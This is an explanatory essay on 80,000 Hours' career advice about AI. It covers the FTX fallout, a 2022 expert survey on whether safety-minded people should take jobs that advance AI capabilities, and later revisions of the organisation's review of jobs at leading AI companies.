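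80,000 Hours' advice will also do more damage if it is wrong and readers follow it without question, because more of them will make the same mistake. The organisation calls its shift to AI a bet and says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on it. But a respondent had warned that people remember headlines and miss the qualifications. A critic on the EA Forum took the shift to mean that 80,000 Hours no longer saw how to do the most good as an open question. Arden Koehler, its web director, replied that organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal. In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, a forum member objected that 80,000 Hours had held no public consultation, but allowed that it might not owe the community one.

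### Guesses about how the community might end

In 80,000 Hours' *Are there myths you feel obliged to support publicly?*, interviewers asked people to suppose that the EA community no longer existed in 20 years and guess why. One imagined a scandal so damaging that almost nobody could risk being openly associated with EA, though they thought EA would carry on in private. Others suggested that causes might split off, talented people might gradually lose interest, or the ideas might become so mainstream that a separate community had no purpose. One couldn't imagine EA disappearing unless someone showed that it didn't make sense.

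FTX collapsed in November 2022. Eric Levitz wrote in *New York* magazine that some of the movement's institutions were "suddenly broke" (quoted in The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*). 80,000 Hours removed most references to Bankman-Fried from its site and had only interim leadership until January 2024. 80,000 Hours (2023) became more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, toned down its language about maximising impact, and told readers to limit the downsides of a plan before seeking the upsides. It still encouraged joining the EA community, but with slightly less emphasis.

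There was a scandal, but it didn't end the community. The respondent had been asked to assume that EA was gone in 20 years and explain why, not to predict whether a scandal would happen or whether EA would survive one. The 20 years also don't end until 2040.

In the instalment on EA's flaws, a respondent worried that people persuaded by longtermism had few good places to donate, leaving a pool of money that "creates conditions for frauds". They meant that dishonest or careless projects might take money from well-meaning donors. This warning fits FTX only loosely, because there a donor committed the fraud, and his victims included his own customers. Better checks on grant recipients wouldn't have uncovered it.

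Other guesses have partly come true. One respondent thought reducing catastrophic risks might become "the thing", and 80,000 Hours has largely narrowed its work to one such risk. However, it still considers itself part of EA, and one organisation's decision doesn't show that the causes have split. Concern about AI has also become mainstream, and about two-thirds of Americans now say AI is moving too fast. But they can believe this without having heard of EA, so it is not what the respondent meant by the ideas becoming mainstream.

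With this many guesses, a partial match isn't surprising. Nobody gave probabilities, and "a damaging scandal" could describe many events.

Some respondents already thought EA's reputation was fragile. One in the diversity instalment thought the greatest threat to the community's existence was that the social justice movement would come to see it as toxic. They didn't mention financial crime. The closest anyone came to raising the danger of relying on one fortune was a complaint that Good Ventures, a foundation and major funder of EA causes, had kept nearly all its investments in Facebook.

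## Whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should take a job that also advances AI "capabilities", meaning what AI systems can do. This was a narrower question than any in the interviews. Such jobs are a good way to learn about AI, and some safety research makes AI more capable anyway. But these jobs may also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

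80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed and knew to have a range of views, and half replied. The article appeared on the EA Forum in mid-October. *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), a digest of that week's posts, reported ten answers. A December recording listed on LanguaTalk credited eleven experts, so 80,000 Hours probably added an answer in between. So at least ten experts wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

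80,000 Hours thought the eleven answers were probably "a reasonable representation" of the range of views among all 22 people. Its staff already knew something about everyone's views, so they could compare the people who answered with those who didn't, but readers can't. Even if the answers cover the range, they don't show how common each view is. Four of the eleven oppose capabilities work by default, so the number among all 22 could be anywhere from four to 15.

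The answers fall roughly into three groups:

- Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 are against such work by default, and Expert 5 comes closest to ruling it out.
- Experts 1, 2, 4, 6 and 11 think it depends on the role or the project.
- Experts 8 and 10 are broadly open to it.

The digest sorted its ten answers similarly, with two mostly in favour, four in the middle and four against. Even Expert 10 thinks speeding up AI is bad, all else equal.

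### How much difference one person makes

Expert 8 thinks one more worried researcher would hardly speed up AI progress, because companies already spend billions of dollars on it. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. If progress were proportional to the number of authors, one more author working for a year would bring later advances forward by about an hour and a half. Expert 8 expects the benefits to be much larger, since the person might go on to lead a new area of safety research or influence what their company does.

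Expert 9 believes that talent in AI is extremely concentrated, and that the top researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of progress. If 60 of the 6,000 authors produced half of all progress, each of the 60 would contribute 50 times the average, and each of the others about half the average. Expert 8's figure, which is an average, would then be too high for most people and far too low for a few.

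The 6,000 authors may also be the wrong group to count. Expert 6 doesn't think most academic machine learning work tackles the main obstacles to AGI. If only 600 of them were working on those obstacles, one more person would increase that smaller group by 1/600.

The effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if the person takes it and what happens if they don't, so even a correct average can differ from it. The effect is smaller than the average if the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, and larger if the company can't find enough staff or if other people build on the new employee's ideas. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours' review of these jobs, gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. It points out that a person who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate, and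 that high salaries suggest a shortage of talent.

Expert 9 also says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they speed up alignment and leave more time for it. The impact exactly doubles only if the two effects are equally valuable. If 300 people worked on safety, one more would increase their number by 1/300, which is 20 times the share in Expert 8's example. Most of the benefit might then come from the safety work, and very little from staying out of capabilities.

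This supports Expert 8's view that an ordinary researcher does little harm. But it also makes a capabilities job look like a poor choice for anyone who could do useful safety work straight away. Expert 8 replies that nobody knows which skills safety work will need. Many people used to see interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as a side issue, and now see it as a valuable long-term bet.

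### What an extra year is worth

Expert 8 doubts that bringing AGI closer today reduces safety much. Expert 3 disagrees. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one, and humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone destroys the world. If progress is steady, those five years are enough to solve half the problem. People would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrives after eight years, they will solve 40% of the problem before it and 50% after it, leaving 10% unsolved when time runs out. Expert 3 is thinking of work in which each step has to wait for the last, so hiring more people wouldn't help much.

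The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If solving the whole problem took only five years with AGI, nobody would need to start before AGI arrived. If people had seven years with AGI instead of five, they would need only six years of work beforehand.

Expert 6 describes one way faster progress now might lengthen the later period. If companies spend more on training large models today, they will have less room to increase spending suddenly around the time of AGI, and the world may have longer to study models that are nearly as capable. In Expert 3's example, losing a year before AGI would leave 5% more of the problem unsolved, and an extra six months afterwards would make up for it. Speeding up could therefore help if it added more than six months after AGI for each year it removed before. Expert 6 doesn't estimate how much time it would add.

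Expert 4 thinks the considerations for and against speeding up AI are of similar weight. If AGI comes sooner, fewer organisations may be building it at the critical time, but governments will have less time to prepare and careful people will have less time to reach senior positions. Expert 4 concludes that nobody should be confident either way. Expert 9 calls it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI so that better models allow better safety research, or so that the most careful company reaches AGI first.

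AI companies are now counting on AGI, or something close to it, to do much of the safety work. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised their plan in notes on a February 2026 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The companies say that once AI starts to automate AI research, they will move a substantial amount of AI labour from speeding up progress to protecting people from it. If this works, the ten years in Expert 3's example could become much shorter. But Cotra still wants people to start now on anything that inherently takes a long time, which is close to Expert 3's advice.

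### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

Some research advances both safety and capabilities. Expert 2's example is amplification, a family of methods in which AI helpers let people supervise more powerful AI. They think, though without high confidence, that it is worth pursuing, because a complete solution to alignment will need research that also advances capabilities. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. 80,000 Hours says this technique has helped developers control their models but has arguably also sped up the whole field.

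Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" reveals little about whether a project is good or bad, and suggests asking about its effects:

- Does it remove an obstacle to AGI, for example by making large models more efficient to train?
- Will it encourage other people to invest more in AI?
- Will it give the world longer with models that are close to AGI?
- Does it make models more useful without making them more dangerous?
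- Does it make new alignment research possible?
- Who will use the results, and how much will the researchers disclose?

Training on human feedback does well on the fourth question, since Expert 6 says that aligning a language model barely improves its understanding of the world. It does badly on the second, because useful products attract investment. The expert doesn't say how to weigh the answers, so two people could agree on all six and still disagree about the project. Expert 6 advises people to avoid work on the obstacles to AGI, even if they would learn a lot from it, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. They add that students needn't worry, because very few student projects end up mattering.

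Expert 5 has a much shorter rule: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." They tell people not to publish advances, release models or code, or show off results that would draw others into the field. The rule is easier to follow than six questions, but a secretive company can still race ahead. Expert 5 therefore adds that the employer shouldn't be pushing the limits of what AI can do.

Expert 3 also prefers secrecy, but wants a team that can recognise when its own system is unsafe and will refuse to release it. If several teams believe they meet this standard, the most overoptimistic one decides what happens to everyone. Expert 3 expects teams that promise to become private "when it matters" to publish too much before then, perhaps because they want to attract good staff. Expert 6 points out that secrecy can fail and may reduce the benefits for alignment.

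Secrecy also makes companies harder for outsiders to check. Companies can partly address this by letting outsiders in. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had embedded a tester in Anthropic for three weeks. Arrangements like this give a few people close access without a job at the company, but the company has to agree to them.

### Changing a company from inside

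Expert 4's main advice is not to underestimate value drift. They wouldn't be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with AI researchers, and came to think the risks were overblown. That person might never have heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

Expert 1 has noticed that people at such companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this. But people who already think alignment is easy are more likely to take the jobs, and others may have changed their minds for good reasons.

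Most of the precautions involve keeping ties outside the company. Expert 4 supports taking a capabilities job to learn, but only for people who stay close to friends worried about AI and keep reading about the risks. Expert 1 would like alignment researchers to spend part of their careers elsewhere, and tells applicants to ask about joining the safety team before settling for a pure capabilities role. Expert 10 warns against becoming so financially or psychologically dependent on the job that it would be hard to leave.

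The experts differ on how much influence they expect employees to have. Expert 10 wants employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer, and the rest asking why the company does what it does and speaking up. Expert 4 would take a job to lobby colleagues only if the job was very senior.

Expert 11 thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build extremely powerful AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. If they can, they may be able to agree on rules that stop many smaller, more reckless companies from forming. Expert 11 considers a capabilities job at a major company worthwhile for someone who can honestly lower by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough.

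Nobody can measure a company's suspicions that precisely, and "by 1%" could mean a fall from 50% to 49% or to 49.5%. But the condition would still exclude many people, because most engineers never deal with a rival company, and Expert 11 tells anyone who can't judge their effect on these relationships to stay out of capabilities research.

Speaking up can also demand much more of a person than two hours a week. On the EA Forum, one person described reporting a bullying manager at News Corporation when they were 23. The company fired the manager, but the person who reported her called it the hardest thing they had ever done and quit straight after the investigation. Another, who had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, became so afraid of retaliation that they kept quiet from then on.

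In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd says that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has left. He thinks people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. They may still do some good in that time, but he advises most people to pick a company whose mission they share. He also suggests that they write down in advance what they will do if the company behaves badly, and keep friends who are willing to challenge them. He adds that anyone who decides they can best help the world by joining a famous company that pays well should question their motives.

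### What 80,000 Hours did with the answers

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI labs that drew on the eleven answers and a follow-up survey. The review repeated some of the experts' wording, including Expert 1's warning to "always assume" that a workplace affects you psychologically. The technical work that 80,000 Hours told readers to be wary of closely matches Expert 6's list of ways to make large models more efficient to train.

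The staff concluded that advancing capabilities was "probably harmful" overall, though many roles, especially junior ones, wouldn't be harmful. They guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend even potentially harmful roles, but said they could easily change their minds. They were unsure which lab was best. A forum commenter asked for firmer advice on this, since an engineer who builds up skills at a lab has to use them for something. A staff member agreed that firmer advice would be useful but had no confident view.

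In May 2024, 80,000 Hours' staff decided to revise their review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, because the events of the previous year had made them more worried. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had later resigned, reportedly after OpenAI failed to give them computing power it had publicly promised. The company had also put financial pressure on departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The version of the review online on 9 May still had essentially the 2023 text, and the major update came in August.

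The overall recommendation in 80,000 Hours' updated review is still "it's complicated". The review says the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, HR and operations, mainly speed up AI. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company a great deal. The 2023 summary listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety as an advantage, but 80,000 Hours has since dropped this and says that hoping to change the culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It still thinks some safety, security and policy jobs at these companies are among the most valuable anywhere.

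80,000 Hours quotes Expert 8's calculation in a footnote and says it is wary of it, because people could use similar reasoning to justify unethical actions. But it also thinks the reasoning has some merit, and doesn't want to rule out ever doing harm as part of a plan to do more good. Where possible, it would rather people gained their experience elsewhere. That is easier than it was in 2022, since government institutes, nonprofits and universities now offer many more safety jobs.

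A third survey also informed the update, but the review doesn't reproduce the answers to either follow-up survey. In September 2026, the review still described the leading companies as they were in summer 2024, with some later additions.

### Objections to recommending the jobs

Some critics think 80,000 Hours shouldn't send people to these companies at all. In 2023, one of them complained to its staff that the job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including IT support and product management, without warning applicants about the companies' behaviour. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advert.

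Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, replied that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. He said the board listed only roles consistent with the review. The critic answered that people could click through and apply without reading the review.

The critic also argued that companies use their safety work to look responsible, which helps them recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. Someone who defended taking the jobs replied that the companies would do this anyway. They added that if a worried person turns down a job, somebody less worried will take it, and the company will have one fewer employee telling colleagues that AI could kill everyone.

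This argument is a better defence of one applicant than of 80,000 Hours, which advises many people. Expert 8 says their calculation doesn't apply to large labs or funders, and the same caution makes sense for a large career adviser. If 80,000 Hours persuaded 100 people to take capabilities jobs, that would be one person for every 60 NeurIPS authors. Its recommendations may also make the companies look more respectable to everyone else.

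80,000 Hours also discloses a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in the company. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued that Anthropic was managing to compete while prioritising safety, and described kinds of impact that he said are possible only at leading AI companies. He knows Anthropic far better than most of its critics do, but he also has a stake in its success.

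Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who consider alignment research hopeless want an indefinite pause, and think joining a company does nothing to achieve it. Those who think AI can't be stopped but will probably go well are much keener on the jobs. None of the eleven experts gave a probability, so their answers can't show whether he is right. But someone could share Expert 9's fears about AI and still accept Expert 8's estimate of how little one researcher speeds it up.
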